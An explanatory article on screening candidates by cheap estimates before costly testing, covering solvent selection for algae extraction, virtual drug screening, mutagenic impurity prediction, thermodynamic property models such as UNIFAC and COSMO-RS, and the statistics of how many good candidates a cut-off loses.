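# Screening by estimate: how far cheap early predictions can safely exclude candidates before costly testing

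## What does it mean to screen candidates by estimate?

Screening by estimate means cheaply predicting some property of many candidates, discarding those with poor predictions, and running expensive tests only on the rest. Engineers use it to choose solvents, and drug companies use it to choose molecules.

Suppose an engineer wants a solvent for extracting oils from algae. A database lists about eight thousand possible solvents, and the laboratory has the time and money to test twenty. The solvent should boil between 40 and 120 °C so that it distils off easily. Nobody has measured all the boiling points, but a formula can estimate each one by adding up contributions from the pieces of the molecule, and a computer can run it over the whole database at almost no cost. The engineer crosses out every solvent whose estimate falls outside the range before choosing which twenty to test.

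Each entry in that database is a *candidate*, meaning anything that a person might either test or drop. The computed boiling point is an *estimate*, a predicted value for a quantity that nobody has measured on this candidate. The laboratory work that the estimate stands in for is the *costly test*. The stage that drops candidates on their estimates before the costly test is the *screen*, and the *cut-off* is the estimated value below which the screen drops a candidate. (A boiling-point range has a second cut-off at the top, which works the other way round.)

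The example is only lightly simplified. König-Mattern, Linke and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided solvent screening for the fractionation of wet microalgae biomass*, started from 8,011 candidates. They used measured boiling points where a database had them and predicted ones otherwise. Limits on structure, melting point and boiling point left 2,205 candidates, and a predicted score for health and environmental hazards left 1,112. Further filters cut the list of conventional solvents to eight, based on how well each should dissolve the contents of the algae and how it should behave when mixed with water. The group tested five, including 1-butanol, which boils at 117.7 °C. An estimate three degrees too high would have removed it.

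### The four outcomes

A screen can exclude good candidates and keep bad ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, meaning they would pass the costly test, and that the screen keeps 200 candidates, including 8 of the good ones.

| | Would pass the costly test | Would fail the costly test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen keeps it | 8 (correctly kept) | 192 (*false acceptances*) | 200 |
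| Screen drops it | 2 (*false rejections*) | 798 (correctly dropped) | 800 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all candidates that have the property the engineer wants, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of candidates with that property that pass the screen, here 8 in 10, or 80%.

This screen greatly helps a laboratory that can run twenty experiments. Twenty candidates drawn at random from the full thousand would include at least one good one about 18% of the time, compared with about 58% if they were drawn from the 200 that pass the screen. However, the screen also excludes two of the ten good candidates.

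The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a screen when the base rate is low, because rejecting bad candidates can account for almost all of the correct decisions. The screen in the table is right about 806 of the 1,000 candidates, or 81%. A screen that rejected all 1,000 would be right about 990, but it would be useless because it would lose every good candidate. Recall distinguishes the two screens, since it is 80% for the first and zero for the second.

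### Why people notice one error and miss the other

Each false acceptance that reaches the bench fails there, and the project records the failure and its cost. The two false rejections are never tested, so nobody learns that they would have passed, and the project's records look the same as if both had been worthless. They are also so rare among the rejects that an engineer who spent all twenty experiments on randomly chosen rejects would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of them.

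Drug discovery can also reject good candidates without anyone finding out. In virtual screening, software predicts how well each molecule in a library will fit a particular site on a protein, and chemists test the molecules with the best scores. *DARC 2.0* (Gowthaman, Lyskov and Karanicolas, 2015) looks back on an earlier screen of 65,000 compounds. The chemists tested the top 21, and 10 of them inhibited the target protein, but the experiment gives no direct information about the other 64,979. The screen was a success by the standards of the field, though the paper acknowledges that the standard is low, since a screen succeeds as long as it finds some hits. An active compound that the software wrongly ranked low "would go unnoticed", and the paper accepts that the library may have held many compounds more potent than the ones studied.

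This probably affects how people adjust their screens. Each failed experiment is a reason to make the cut-off stricter, and nothing in ordinary work shows that it should be looser. A team that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to drop too many candidates.

In the algae study, one more round of screening by estimate would have excluded the best solvent. Of the five solvents that König-Mattern and colleagues tested, 2-butanol was predicted to dissolve the oils least well once saturated with water. For one class of oils, its predicted solubility was about a hundred times lower than the next-worst solvent's. Yet it gave the highest yield, 34%, compared with about 1% for hexane, the conventional choice. The prediction may well have been sound. The researchers think 2-butanol did well because it takes up a lot of water and can therefore get into wet cells, which mattered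 more than solubility. If they had used this last solubility estimate to drop the weakest of the five, they would not have found out what they had lost, because the other four also beat hexane and the project would still have looked like a success.

People can discover false rejections when they have a second source of information. The hazard-prediction software in the same study marked some solvents as unsuitable although their safety data sheets listed no such hazard, and König-Mattern and colleagues put those solvents back by hand. This correction isn't possible for a molecule that nobody has studied, because there are no existing safety data to check.

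Some groups also test a candidate that they expect to do badly. In *Pyrolysis-Oil Methoxyphenol Extraction*, Ormazábal-Latorre, Cea-Klapp and colleagues (2026) looked for solvents to recover valuable compounds from an oil made by heating plant matter. They used predictions and a ranking to narrow more than 1,700 solvents to 156 and then to 40. They tested three in the laboratory, along with 2-butanol as a deliberate negative reference. 2-butanol had performed best in the algae work, so a solvent's suitability evidently depends on the task. A negative reference can show whether the model correctly predicts that a solvent will do badly, but not how many good solvents the model missed, which would take tests on a fair sample of the rejects.

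### Three uses of an estimate

How much a false rejection matters depends on how people use the estimate. The mildest use is to rank the candidates and test the most promising first.

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, have thought carefully about this use because they may have to read ten thousand titles and abstracts to find a few relevant ones. O'Mara-Eves, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*, examined 44 papers on software that predicts which abstracts are relevant. They judged it safe to let the software decide the reading order, but called letting it eliminate abstracts unread "promising, but not yet fully proven", although they had more confidence in it for highly technical and clinical subjects. Most of the papers suggested that reviewers could save between 30% and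 70% of the work, sometimes while missing 5% of the relevant studies. In 2019, *Evaluation of an automatic article selection method for timelier updates* similarly concluded that ordering is safe and that automatic elimination by cut-off is not recommended practice. Both verdicts are too old to show how well current software would do, but the distinction between ordering and elimination doesn't depend on the software. If people will read every abstract anyway, a bad estimate only delays the discovery of a relevant paper.

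The second use is to drop candidates for good. Ranking candidates also does this when the budget is fixed, because the budget imposes a cut-off even if nobody chose its value. The chemists in the 65,000-compound screen worked from a ranking and stopped after 21 tests, which excluded the twenty-second compound just as a formal cut-off would have.

An estimate that does better than chance is good enough for deciding which candidates to test first, but using it to drop candidates requires that good ones rarely fall below the cut-off. How rarely depends on the purpose. An engineer who needs one solvent that works can accept losing two good ones out of ten, as long as the other eight are about as good. A systematic reviewer wants all the relevant studies, because the missing ones might have changed the conclusion. In both cases, the candidates that pass the screen still go through the full test,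 so no solvent reaches a factory based on its estimate alone.

The third use removes that protection, because a favourable estimate is enough to declare a candidate safe and put it into use without the costly test. Drug regulators allow this for certain impurities, which are traces of other chemicals left in a drug when it is made. Some of these might be mutagenic, meaning that they damage DNA. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a substance and looks for mutations. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug companies and regulators, accepts a prediction from chemical structure as the initial evaluation for impurities at daily doses of up to 1 mg. Under its M7 guideline, a manufacturer needs two predictions, one from expert rules and one from a statistical model. If neither raises an alert, the manufacturer may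 conclude that the impurity is of no mutagenic concern, and according to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* the guideline recommends no further testing. An Ames result overrules the predictions wherever one exists, but there will often be none after two predictions without an alert.

A practical reason for the rule is that many impurities occur only in traces or are unstable, so isolating or making enough for a biological test is often difficult or impossible (*Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*). Without an estimate, there may be no information at all. Still, the estimate must be far more reliable here than in the other two uses, because no later stage will catch its mistakes.

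### When the candidate being sought is a danger

A safety screen looks for dangerous candidates, so the same two errors have different consequences. Keeping a candidate means sending it on for testing or control, and dropping it means clearing it. In a screen of a medicine's impurities for mutagens, a false acceptance is a harmless impurity that somebody tests unnecessarily, and a false rejection is a mutagen that goes into the medicine. Recall is the share of the mutagens that the screen catches.

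Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, measured how often this happens. Drug companies ran the two kinds of prediction on 15,886 of their own chemicals for which they already had Ames results. The base rate of mutagens was 17.25%. For 10,083 of the chemicals both methods gave a clear answer:

| Statistical model | Expert rules | Chemicals | Share that were mutagens | Mutagens (approx.) |
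|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | 748 |
| Negative | Positive | 499 | 37.5% | 187 |
| Positive | Negative | 353 | 24.7% | 87 |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | 646 |

The last row holds the chemicals that two clean predictions would clear, and 8.1% of them were mutagens. Because the row is so large, it contains about 646 of the roughly 1,670 mutagens in the table, so recall was about 61%. About 16.5% of all the chemicals in the table were mutagens, so two clean predictions only halved the risk.

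That is probably too harsh a picture of the rule in practice. Amberg and colleagues point out that 8.1% is in the same range as the reproducibility of the Ames test, so some of the apparent misses may be laboratory errors. They also warn that the data may be biased, because companies have generally run the Ames test only on impurities that already looked suspicious. Experts can also review the predictions before anyone relies on them, though review seems to change few of the negative ones. When the US Food and Drug Administration analysed 519 impurities, expert review changed 2.1% of the negative predictions to positive.

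The reversal also changes which default is cautious. When König-Mattern and colleagues had no boiling point for a solvent, they kept it as a candidate "to prevent false exclusion", which is sensible when the worst outcome is a wasted experiment. They did the same in their hazard filter. The hazard software could not handle ionic liquids, which are salts that melt below 100 °C, so the researchers gave all of them a perfect score. This kept useful solvents from being excluded but could also let hazardous ones through, and it was acceptable only because the researchers checked those liquids by hand at the end. A pure safety screen would instead treat every chemical without a prediction as dangerous. Amberg and colleagues consider that policy for drug impurities and reject it, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of prediction, raise costs and delay new medicines.

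Wrongly clearing a chemical is a false rejection that may also go unnoticed, even though the chemical goes into use, where its harm might be discovered. For example, a trace impurity in a drug that slightly raises the risk of cancer among the people who take it would be very hard to identify from their medical records.

Developers of AI models face the same choices when they use small training runs or a few quick benchmark scores to decide which models to train in full, which evaluations to run and which models need a complete safety assessment. They also face these choices when testing a single model for different behaviours. For example, if a quick test finds no sign of deception, they have to decide whether that is enough reason to stop looking.

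## How do chemical engineers use estimated properties, and when do they switch to measured ones?

Chemical engineers estimate a property when nobody has measured it, or when they have far more candidates than they can test. They switch to measured values for the few designs that pass the screening, and sooner if a small error could change the decision.

### Adding up the pieces of a molecule

The boiling-point formula in the solvent example is a *group contribution* method. Industry uses many thousands of chemicals, but most are built from the same few dozen kinds of fragment, such as the CH3 group at the end of a carbon chain or the OH group in an alcohol. If each fragment always adds the same amount to a property, chemists can work out those amounts from measured substances and add them up to estimate the property of an unmeasured one.

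Kevin Joback and Robert Reid developed one of the best-known versions in the 1980s. Their boiling-point formula starts from 198.2 kelvin and adds a fixed value for every group. Acetone has two CH3 groups, worth 23.58 each, and one ketone group (a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen), worth 76.75:

198.2 + 2 × 23.58 + 76.75 = 322.1 K

That is 49 °C, which is 7 degrees below acetone's actual boiling point of about 329 K, or 56 °C. Joback and Reid got their values by fitting the formula to measured boiling points for 438 substances. Acetone is so common that it was probably one of them. If so, the 7 degrees are what was left over after fitting, rather than an error of prediction.

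The formula assumes that groups add up without affecting each other, so it doesn't account for how they are arranged. 1-butanol and 2-butanol, two of the solvents in the algae study, contain the same atoms in a different order. The formula gives 110 °C for both, but 1-butanol boils at about 118 °C and 2-butanol at about 99.5 °C. A screen that used this formula with an upper limit of 105 °C would have excluded 2-butanol, which gave the highest yield in that study.

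The formula also adds 22.88 degrees for every CH2 group, however long the chain already is, but each extra group actually raises the boiling point by less than the one before. Its estimates are therefore worst for very short and very long chains. It gives 245 K for ethane, which has two carbon atoms and boils at 185 K, and 657 K for eicosane, which has twenty and boils at about 617 K.

Putnam, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Prediction of Infinite Dilution Activity Coefficients using COSMO-RS* when it is reasonable to assume that a group of atoms contributes the same amount in different molecules. The carbon–oxygen double bond contributes about as much in one ketone as in another, but in an organic acid it sits next to an OH group and behaves differently. The usual remedy is to treat the whole acid fragment as a separate group. This works only if there are enough measured acids to fit the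 new value, and each added group makes the method a little less general.

A single measurement of a similar substance can greatly improve an estimate. Koudous, Both and colleagues (2014), in *Process design based on physicochemical properties*, suggest starting from a related compound whose boiling point is known. For example, 2-butanone is acetone with one more CH2 group. The estimation formula alone puts its boiling point at 345 K, almost 8 degrees too low. Starting from acetone's measured 329.2 K and adding 22.88 for the extra group gives 352.1 K, close to the true value of about 352.7 K. The formula's error is nearly the same for both ketones, so most of it cancels.

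### Estimating how liquids behave when mixed

An engineer who wants to recover a solvent by distillation also has to know how it behaves in a mixture. In an ideal mixture, each substance evaporates in proportion to its share of the liquid. Real molecules attract some neighbours more than others, and the *activity coefficient*, written γ, corrects for this:

pressure of a substance in the vapour = its share of the liquid × γ × its vapour pressure when pure

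A γ of 1 means ideal behaviour, and a γ of 2 means that twice as much of the substance escapes into the vapour as in an ideal mixture. γ depends on temperature and composition, and is usually furthest from 1 at infinite dilution, when there is only a trace of one substance in another. Researchers often state errors in the natural logarithm, ln γ, where an error of 0.1 is an error of about 10% in γ.

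The most accurate way to get activity coefficients is to measure the mixture. *NRTL* and *UNIQUAC* are *fitted correlations*, which are equations whose parameters come from measurements of the mixture in question. They have a few adjustable parameters for each pair of substances. Somebody measures the pair, typically by boiling it at several compositions and analysing the liquid and the vapour, and a computer adjusts the parameters until the equation matches the data. According to Hoffmann, Specht and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy*, a fitted equation can then make predictions at temperatures and compositions that nobody has tested. It can also handle a mixture of many substances if there are data for every pair, which means ten pairs for a mixture of five substances.

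A *predictive method* needs no measurements of the substance or mixture in question. The most widely used one for mixtures is *UNIFAC*, which applies group contribution to activity coefficients. Unlike Joback's formula, it includes interactions between groups. To predict how ethanol mixes with hexane, the software first splits ethanol into CH3, CH2 and OH, and hexane into two CH3 and four CH2 groups. It then treats the liquid as a soup of loose groups and adds two terms:

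ln γ = (effect of molecular size and shape) + (effect of group interactions)

The first term uses a tabulated volume and surface area for each group. The second term compares each group's surroundings in the mixture with its surroundings in the pure liquid, using a table of how strongly each kind of group interacts with every other kind. In the original version, an interaction parameter *a* enters as exp(−*a*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Modified UNIFAC (Dortmund), which engineers now generally treat as the standard, makes *a* itself depend on temperature.

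CH3 and CH2 share their interaction parameters, so this example needs only the entry for hydrocarbon groups with OH. Researchers can fit that entry to data on many other alcohols and hydrocarbons, so UNIFAC can make a prediction for a pair that nobody has tested. But Hayer, Hasse and Jirasek (2024), in *Modified UNIFAC 2.0*, report that the published version has parameters for only 39% of the possible pairs of main groups, and one missing entry prevents a prediction. More parameters exist, but companies have to pay for them. DDBST's *The UNIFAC Consortium* (2025) lists 755 published parameter sets and 2,179 available to members.

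*COSMO-RS* starts from quantum chemistry instead of the table of groups. The first step calculates how electric charge would spread over the surface of each molecule if an ideal conductor surrounded it. The second step calculates how patches of surface with different charges would pair up in the mixture. Putnam and colleagues wrote in the early 2000s that the first step usually took one processor a night per molecule. It only has to be done once for each molecule, and the second step takes seconds, so COSMO-RS can screen a large database of compounds. *COSMO-SAC* is a related method with open-source versions.

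"Predictive" is a slightly misleading name for these methods, because they all rest on measurements of other substances. UNIFAC needs hundreds of fitted parameters. COSMO-RS has only 16 in the version that Putnam and colleagues used, and none is specific to a chemical group, but these were also fitted to data. Some estimates rest on other estimates. DDBST offers its members a table that includes UNIFAC parameters fitted to artificial data from COSMO-RS, especially for reactive mixtures, which are presumably hard to measure.

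### How large are the errors?

*Performance of a Conductor-Like Screening Model for Real Solvents Model* (Grensemann and Gmehling, 2005) compares the methods on more than 1,360 sets of measurements of boiling mixtures. Each method's error is the difference between its predicted vapour composition and the measured one, in mole percent (percentage points of the molecules in the vapour). DDBST later published a similar comparison on 1,362 sets that also includes the original UNIFAC and the assumption of ideal mixing.

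| Method | Fitted to the mixture itself? | Mean deviation (mole %) |
|---|---|---|
| UNIQUAC | Yes | 0.59 |
| Modified UNIFAC (Dortmund) | No | 0.94 |
| Original UNIFAC | No | 1.45 |
| COSMO-RS(Ol), 2005 comparison | No | 2.45 |
| COSMO-RS(Ol), DDBST's comparison | No | 1.89 |
| Ideal mixture (every γ = 1) | No | 5.90 |

On these figures, modified UNIFAC removes about 84% of the error from assuming ideal behaviour, without being fitted to the particular mixture. That is very good for a method that costs almost nothing to use. COSMO-RS(Ol), one version of COSMO-RS, is clearly less accurate but still much better than the ideal assumption.

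However, the test was probably easier for some methods than for others. UNIQUAC's 0.59 is the error left after fitting it to the same mixtures, so it reflects the quality of the fit and the data. Modified UNIFAC may have had a similar advantage, because its developers fitted it to measurements from the Dortmund Data Bank, which also supplied the test data. Hayer and colleagues say that nobody has disclosed which measurements were used, but that they probably resemble those in today's comparisons. If so, modified UNIFAC's 0.94 is also partly a fitting error, and an engineer should expect a larger error for a new mixture. The overlap matters less for COSMO-RS, which has too few parameters to overfit much.

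Overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the methods, since Putnam and colleagues found one too, even though one of them, Andreas Klamt, invented COSMO-RS. In their comparison, the average error in γ for traces of one substance in another, without water, was 12% for modified UNIFAC and 46% for COSMO-RS.

Average errors also hide large differences between kinds of mixture. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of COSMO-SAC Models for Predictions of Fluid Phase Equilibria*, Fingerhut, Chen and colleagues tested models on 29,173 activity coefficients at infinite dilution. For mixtures without water, modified UNIFAC was typically off by a factor of about 1.3 and the better COSMO-SAC version by about 1.65. For mixtures with water, modified UNIFAC was off by a factor of about 4 and COSMO-SAC by about 3. Modified UNIFAC was the most accurate overall, but it also made some extremely large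 errors. Those outliers may matter more than the average in screening, because an error that large can put a candidate on the wrong side of almost any cut-off.

Fingerhut and colleagues found that accuracy depended mainly on the chemical families involved, so false rejections may be concentrated in certain families. If a method is wrong in the same direction for a whole family, a fixed cut-off can eliminate that family. Some of these biases are deliberate. Hoffmann, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning atomic interactions for the thermodynamics of liquid mixtures* that modified UNIFAC underestimates the activity coefficients of alkanes in water. Its developers accepted this to get better results for alcohols in water, which is sensible unless the engineer is working with alkanes.

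Newer tests check whether a method can predict that two liquids will separate into layers, as oil and water do. Antolović, Stephan and Vrabec (2025), in *High-throughput application and evaluation of the COSMO-SAC model*, ran COSMO-SAC on 2,478 pairs of substances known to separate. The 2010 version of the model predicted separation for 2,155 of them, a recall of 87%. A screen that kept only the pairs predicted to separate would have wrongly excluded the other 323.

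This result is easy to overrate because the test used only pairs that separate in reality. It therefore did not measure how often the model predicts layers in liquids that mix completely. The search for layers also ran from 0 to 1,000 K, so a prediction of separation could count as correct even at the wrong temperature. Where the researchers compared temperatures, the average error was 82 degrees, although they note that a small error in composition can produce a large error in temperature.

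Antolović and colleagues nevertheless recommend the model for choosing solvents, because it gets trends right. For example, it correctly predicts how separation changes when acetonitrile is mixed with progressively longer alkanes, even though it gets the exact boundaries wrong. An error shared by all members of a family does little harm when an engineer ranks them against each other, as with the two ketones, but it can do a lot of harm when the engineer compares each one with a fixed limit.

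Machine learning has improved on both kinds of predictive method. Hoffmann, Specht and colleagues trained a neural network called HANNA on about 824,000 measurements of binary mixtures and tested it on mixtures they kept out of training. They found that, among mixtures that separate and that both methods could handle, HANNA correctly identified the separation in 89% and modified UNIFAC in 74%. This comparison is stricter than the COSMO-SAC one because the model had to predict separation under the measured conditions.

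COGNAC, which Hoffmann, Schmitt and colleagues introduced in October 2026, keeps UNIFAC's equations but replaces the fixed groups with individual atoms. A neural network sets each atom's parameters from the atoms within four bonds of it. This addresses the assumption that groups don't affect each other. In the fitted model, the OH group in 1-hexanol strongly affects how the nearest carbon atom interacts with water, but has little effect on the next one and hardly any on the rest. COGNAC's median error on unseen binary mixtures was 13–32% lower than HANNA's and 8–53% lower than modified UNIFAC's, depending on the type of data. It also gave predictions for the half of the mixtures that modified UNIFAC could not describe.

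These tests are fairer than the 2005 one, but they still don't cover every kind of extrapolation. The researchers split the data by mixture, so each test mixture was new to the model, but its molecules may well have appeared in training as parts of other mixtures. Predictions could be less accurate for a solvent unlike anything in the database.

In the same paper, Hoffmann and colleagues also tested predictions of *azeotropes*, mixtures whose vapour has the same composition as the liquid, so that ordinary distillation cannot separate them any further. COGNAC, the best method overall, correctly classified 92.5% of 25,894 measurements of binary mixtures. But it did poorly on the few mixtures that have two azeotropes at the same temperature, getting only 2 of 58 such measurements right, compared with 28 for modified UNIFAC and 36 for HANNA.

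### Filling in the table from its own entries

Another method, *matrix completion*, estimates missing data without using any chemistry. It starts with a table that has a row for each dissolved substance (solute), a column for each solvent, and cells for the measured ln γ at infinite dilution. Most cells are empty, and the method fills them by finding patterns in the cells that have values.

| | Solvent X | Solvent Y |
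|---|---|---|
| Solute A | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Solute B | 1.0 | ? |

For solute A, the value in Y is three times the value in X. If the same pattern holds for solute B, the missing value is 3.0. Another way to get this value is to give each row and column a hidden number (1 for A, 2 for B, 0.5 for X and 1.5 for Y) and multiply the two. Real tables need several hidden numbers per row and column, and the prediction is the sum of their products. The computer finds these numbers by adjusting them until the predictions match the measured cells as closely as possible, then uses them to fill the empty cells.

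Jirasek, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning in Thermodynamics*, predicted activity coefficients (γ) for 240 solutes in 250 solvents. Of the 60,000 solute-solvent pairs, only 4,094, or 6.8%, had measurements. To test the method, the researchers predicted each measured value after training on all the others. About 80% of the predictions were within 0.3 of the measured ln γ, and 48% were within 0.1. The measurements are typically uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2, which left little room for improvement.

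On the 3,342 mixtures that modified UNIFAC could also predict, matrix completion came within 0.1 of the measured value for 50.0%, and UNIFAC for 37.4%. If anything, the comparison favors UNIFAC, because its developers may have used some of those measurements, whereas matrix completion predicted each mixture without using that mixture's measurement.

The method cannot predict anything for a substance with no measurements, and Jirasek and colleagues included only solutes and solvents with at least two. The test also used only measured cells. Chemists don't choose mixtures at random, so the other 55,906 cells may follow the patterns less well.

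Researchers have since combined the two approaches by filling the gaps in UNIFAC's table of group interactions. This table is much smaller than a table of substances, and one new entry can help with thousands of mixtures. In *Advancing Thermodynamic Group-Contribution Methods by Machine Learning* (2024), the original UNIFAC could handle only 58% of the binary mixtures in the data, while the completed version could handle all of them. Hayer and colleagues did the same for modified UNIFAC and nearly halved its mean error in ln γ on the mixtures that both versions could predict. They measured that improvement on data used to train the new version, but they also ran two tests on held-out data. The same technique can fill gaps in a table of AI models and their benchmark scores.

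### From the first screen to a detailed design

Suppose the engineer who started with eight thousand solvents goes on to design a plant that must recover the solvent from a mixture with water and oil. The first screen needs only rough values for the properties of pure substances. Even at this stage, the engineer uses measured boiling points where a database has them, as in the algae study.

Once engineers have a shortlist of perhaps a hundred solvents, they need to know how each behaves in mixtures, including whether it dissolves the oil and whether it separates from water or forms an azeotrope with it. Estimates from UNIFAC or COSMO-RS are accurate enough to compare solvents and to sketch the sequence of extraction and distillation steps, a stage engineers call conceptual design. Koudous and colleagues stress the value of getting close to the best process at this stage, because changes become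 more expensive as a project advances. They recommend searching databases first, calculating what is missing, and measuring what remains.

Next, the engineer simulates the whole plant for two or three of the best solvents, which requires activity coefficients for every pair of substances. In 1996 Eric Carlson, an engineer at the simulation company Aspen Technology, published decision trees for choosing the equations. For ordinary mixtures of polar liquids, he recommended NRTL, UNIQUAC or a similar equation if parameters for the pairs are available, and UNIFAC if they are not. In practice, engineers often use fitted parameters for the important pairs and estimates for the minor ones. They can then vary each estimate to see whether the cost of the plant changes much.

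For the detailed design, the engineer sets the height of each column and the size of each pump. If an estimate for a pair of compounds still has a large effect on the result, the laboratory measures that pair and the engineer fits the NRTL or UNIQUAC model to the data. The company may then run a trial in a small column before it orders equipment. These measurements reveal false acceptances, such as a solvent that forms an azeotrope with water, but they can't reveal false rejections from the first screen.

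Engineers don't measure everything at the start because doing so can be expensive. Koudous and colleagues say that measuring a full set of properties for a valuable plant substance may take up to 50 grams of pure material. Some of these substances are not for sale, and others cost tens of thousands of euros. Extracting enough in the laboratory takes 20 to 30 kilograms of plant matter. The researchers save some of this effort by working out which separation methods are possible. If the product is a solid, for example, there is little point in measuring a boiling curve.

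### The same error can be harmless or decisive

How accurate an estimate must be depends on how close the design is to a limit, and distillation shows this very clearly. Suppose that a column has to separate two liquids into products that are each 99% pure. The *relative volatility*, α, is the factor by which boiling enriches the vapour in the more volatile liquid. It depends directly on the activity coefficients and the vapour pressures of the pure liquids:

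α = (γ₁ × vapour pressure₁) / (γ₂ × vapour pressure₂)

An error of 5% in γ₁ is therefore also an error of 5% in α.

A distillation column works like a stack of repeated boilings, called stages. Each stage multiplies the ratio of the more volatile liquid to the less volatile one by α. This ratio has to rise from 1:99 at the bottom to 99:1 at the top, which is an increase by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The smallest possible number of stages, *N*, is the number for which α multiplied by itself *N* times gives 9,801:

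*N* = ln 9,801 / ln α ≈ 9.19 / ln α

This is the Fenske equation for 99% purity at both ends. It assumes that α is the same throughout the column and that all the vapour leaving the top is condensed and sent back down, so a working column needs more stages. Here are the results for two pairs of similar values:

| Relative volatility | Vapour above a 50:50 liquid | Minimum stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 66.7% | 13 |
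| 1.90 | 65.5% | 14 |
| 1.10 | 52.4% | 96 |
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 188 |

An error of about 5% adds one stage in the first case but nearly doubles the number of stages in the second. If α falls by another 5%, to about 1, no number of stages will separate the mixture.

In the middle column of the table, the difference in vapour composition is 1.2 percentage points in both cases, only slightly more than modified UNIFAC's average deviation of 0.94. An ordinary prediction error can therefore double the estimated height of a distillation column when α is close to 1. Even fitted UNIQUAC's average deviation, 0.59, is about half the 1.2-point difference.

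Suppose a screen drops every design that needs more than 100 stages. A design with a true α of 2.0 would pass even if the estimate were 45% too low. A design with a true α of 1.10 should also pass, but the screen would wrongly reject it if α were estimated at 1.05. In 1997 the chemical engineer Costas Maranas proposed accounting for this uncertainty in computer searches for new molecules by requiring each molecule to meet its specification with a chosen probability. The closer a molecule is to the limit, the more accurate its estimate must be to meet this requirement.

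Engineers face separations this close to the limit. *Accuracy of Predictive Thermodynamic Models for Modeling Difficult Separation Processes* (2015) examined UNIFAC and a COSMO model on two difficult problems from refining and biofuels. One was using a polar solvent to separate hydrocarbons with four to six carbon atoms and similar boiling points. The study concluded that, depending on the situation, the predictions may not be accurate enough for reliable design. The average errors in the 2005 comparison may overstate the error for some pairs of very similar molecules, which tend to mix almost ideally, but adding a polar solvent removes that advantage.

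Switching to published measurements doesn't always solve the problem either. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites* reports that three major reference works disagreed on the boiling points of more than half of 73 common chemicals, sometimes by enough to affect calculations. An engineer can ignore most of these discrepancies if the mixture has an α of 2.0, but at 1.05 would probably need careful new measurements of the mixture itself before deciding whether to build the column.

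## How many good candidates does a cut-off lose?

A screen that keeps the top fifth of candidates loses about 2% of the very best if its estimates are good, and about half if they are poor. These figures come from a simple statistical model that psychologists were using in the 1930s to judge hiring tests.

### The standard model

In the model, the true values and the estimates both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). For simplicity, both are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A candidate with a true value of 2.33 is then better than 99% of the others.

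The *correlation coefficient*, *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the estimates follow the true values. At 1 the two match perfectly, and at 0 the estimates carry no information. In the *bivariate normal* model, each estimate is a mixture of truth and noise:

estimate = *r* × true value + √(1 − *r*²) × noise

The noise comes from the same bell curve and is independent of the true value. The two multipliers keep the standard deviation of the estimates at 1, because *r*² and 1 − *r*² add to 1.

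A candidate with true value *t* survives a cut-off *c* if its estimate is above *c*, which happens when the noise is greater than (*c* − *rt*) / √(1 − *r*²). Since the bell curve is symmetrical, the probability is:

chance of survival = Φ((*rt* − *c*) / √(1 − *r*²))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. To keep the top 20% by estimate, *c* is 0.84. If *r* is 0.5, a candidate with a true value of 2.33 gets (0.5 × 2.33 − 0.84) / 0.87, or about 0.37, so its chance of survival is about 64%. One with a true value of 3 has a 78% chance. The average chance across the best 1% is 71%.

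| *r* | Share of the best 1% that survive if the screen keeps 20% | Share the screen must keep to lose only 5% of the best 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 78% |

Even at an *r* of 0.3, the screen keeps more than twice as many of the best candidates as random choice, which would keep 20% of them. But it is a poor basis for exclusion, because keeping 95% of the best candidates would mean testing more than three quarters of the list. The screen in the four-outcome table near the start, which kept 200 of 1,000 candidates and 8 of the 10 good ones, corresponds to an *r* of just under 0.6.

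An estimation method's *r* depends on the spread of the candidates as well as on the size of the errors, so it can differ from one set of candidates to another. Suppose a formula for boiling points has a typical error of 20 degrees. In a database where the true boiling points have a standard deviation of 80 degrees, *r* is 0.97. In a shortlist where the standard deviation is 15 degrees, the same formula has an *r* of 0.6. An engineer who has seen the formula work well on the whole database could therefore trust it too much when choosing from the shortlist.

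### From hiring tests to selection in stages

In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables based on this model for employers who used hiring tests. They pointed out that a test with an *r* of 0.5 could be valuable to an employer with many applicants for each job. Many psychologists thought such a test was nearly useless, since it reduces the typical error in predicting someone's performance by only 13%. But if half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the top fifth by test score, about 78% of the people hired will do well.

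This is the share of survivors that are good, not recall. The same test turns away about 69% of the applicants who would have done well. The employer may not mind, since even a perfect test would have turned away 60% of them for lack of vacancies.

In 1951 the statistician William Cochran extended the mathematics to selection in stages, which plant breeders use when they grow many varieties in small trials and then retest the best. Young (1968), in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Screening Procedures*, studied the same problem for compounds that might be active against cancer.

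Each additional screen can exclude more good candidates. Suppose candidates must pass two screens, each with an *r* of 0.5 and a cut-off that a fifth of the original list would pass. If the screens' errors are independent, about 51% of the best 1% pass both, compared with 71% for one screen.

### A screen with four stages

*Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines* (Woo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) simulates a longer sequence of this kind, with 100,000 imaginary molecules and four computer models. In order, the models need 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation per molecule. Each stage drops some molecules and passes the rest to the next model. A molecule counts as good if its score from the last model is among the top 100 of the full list.

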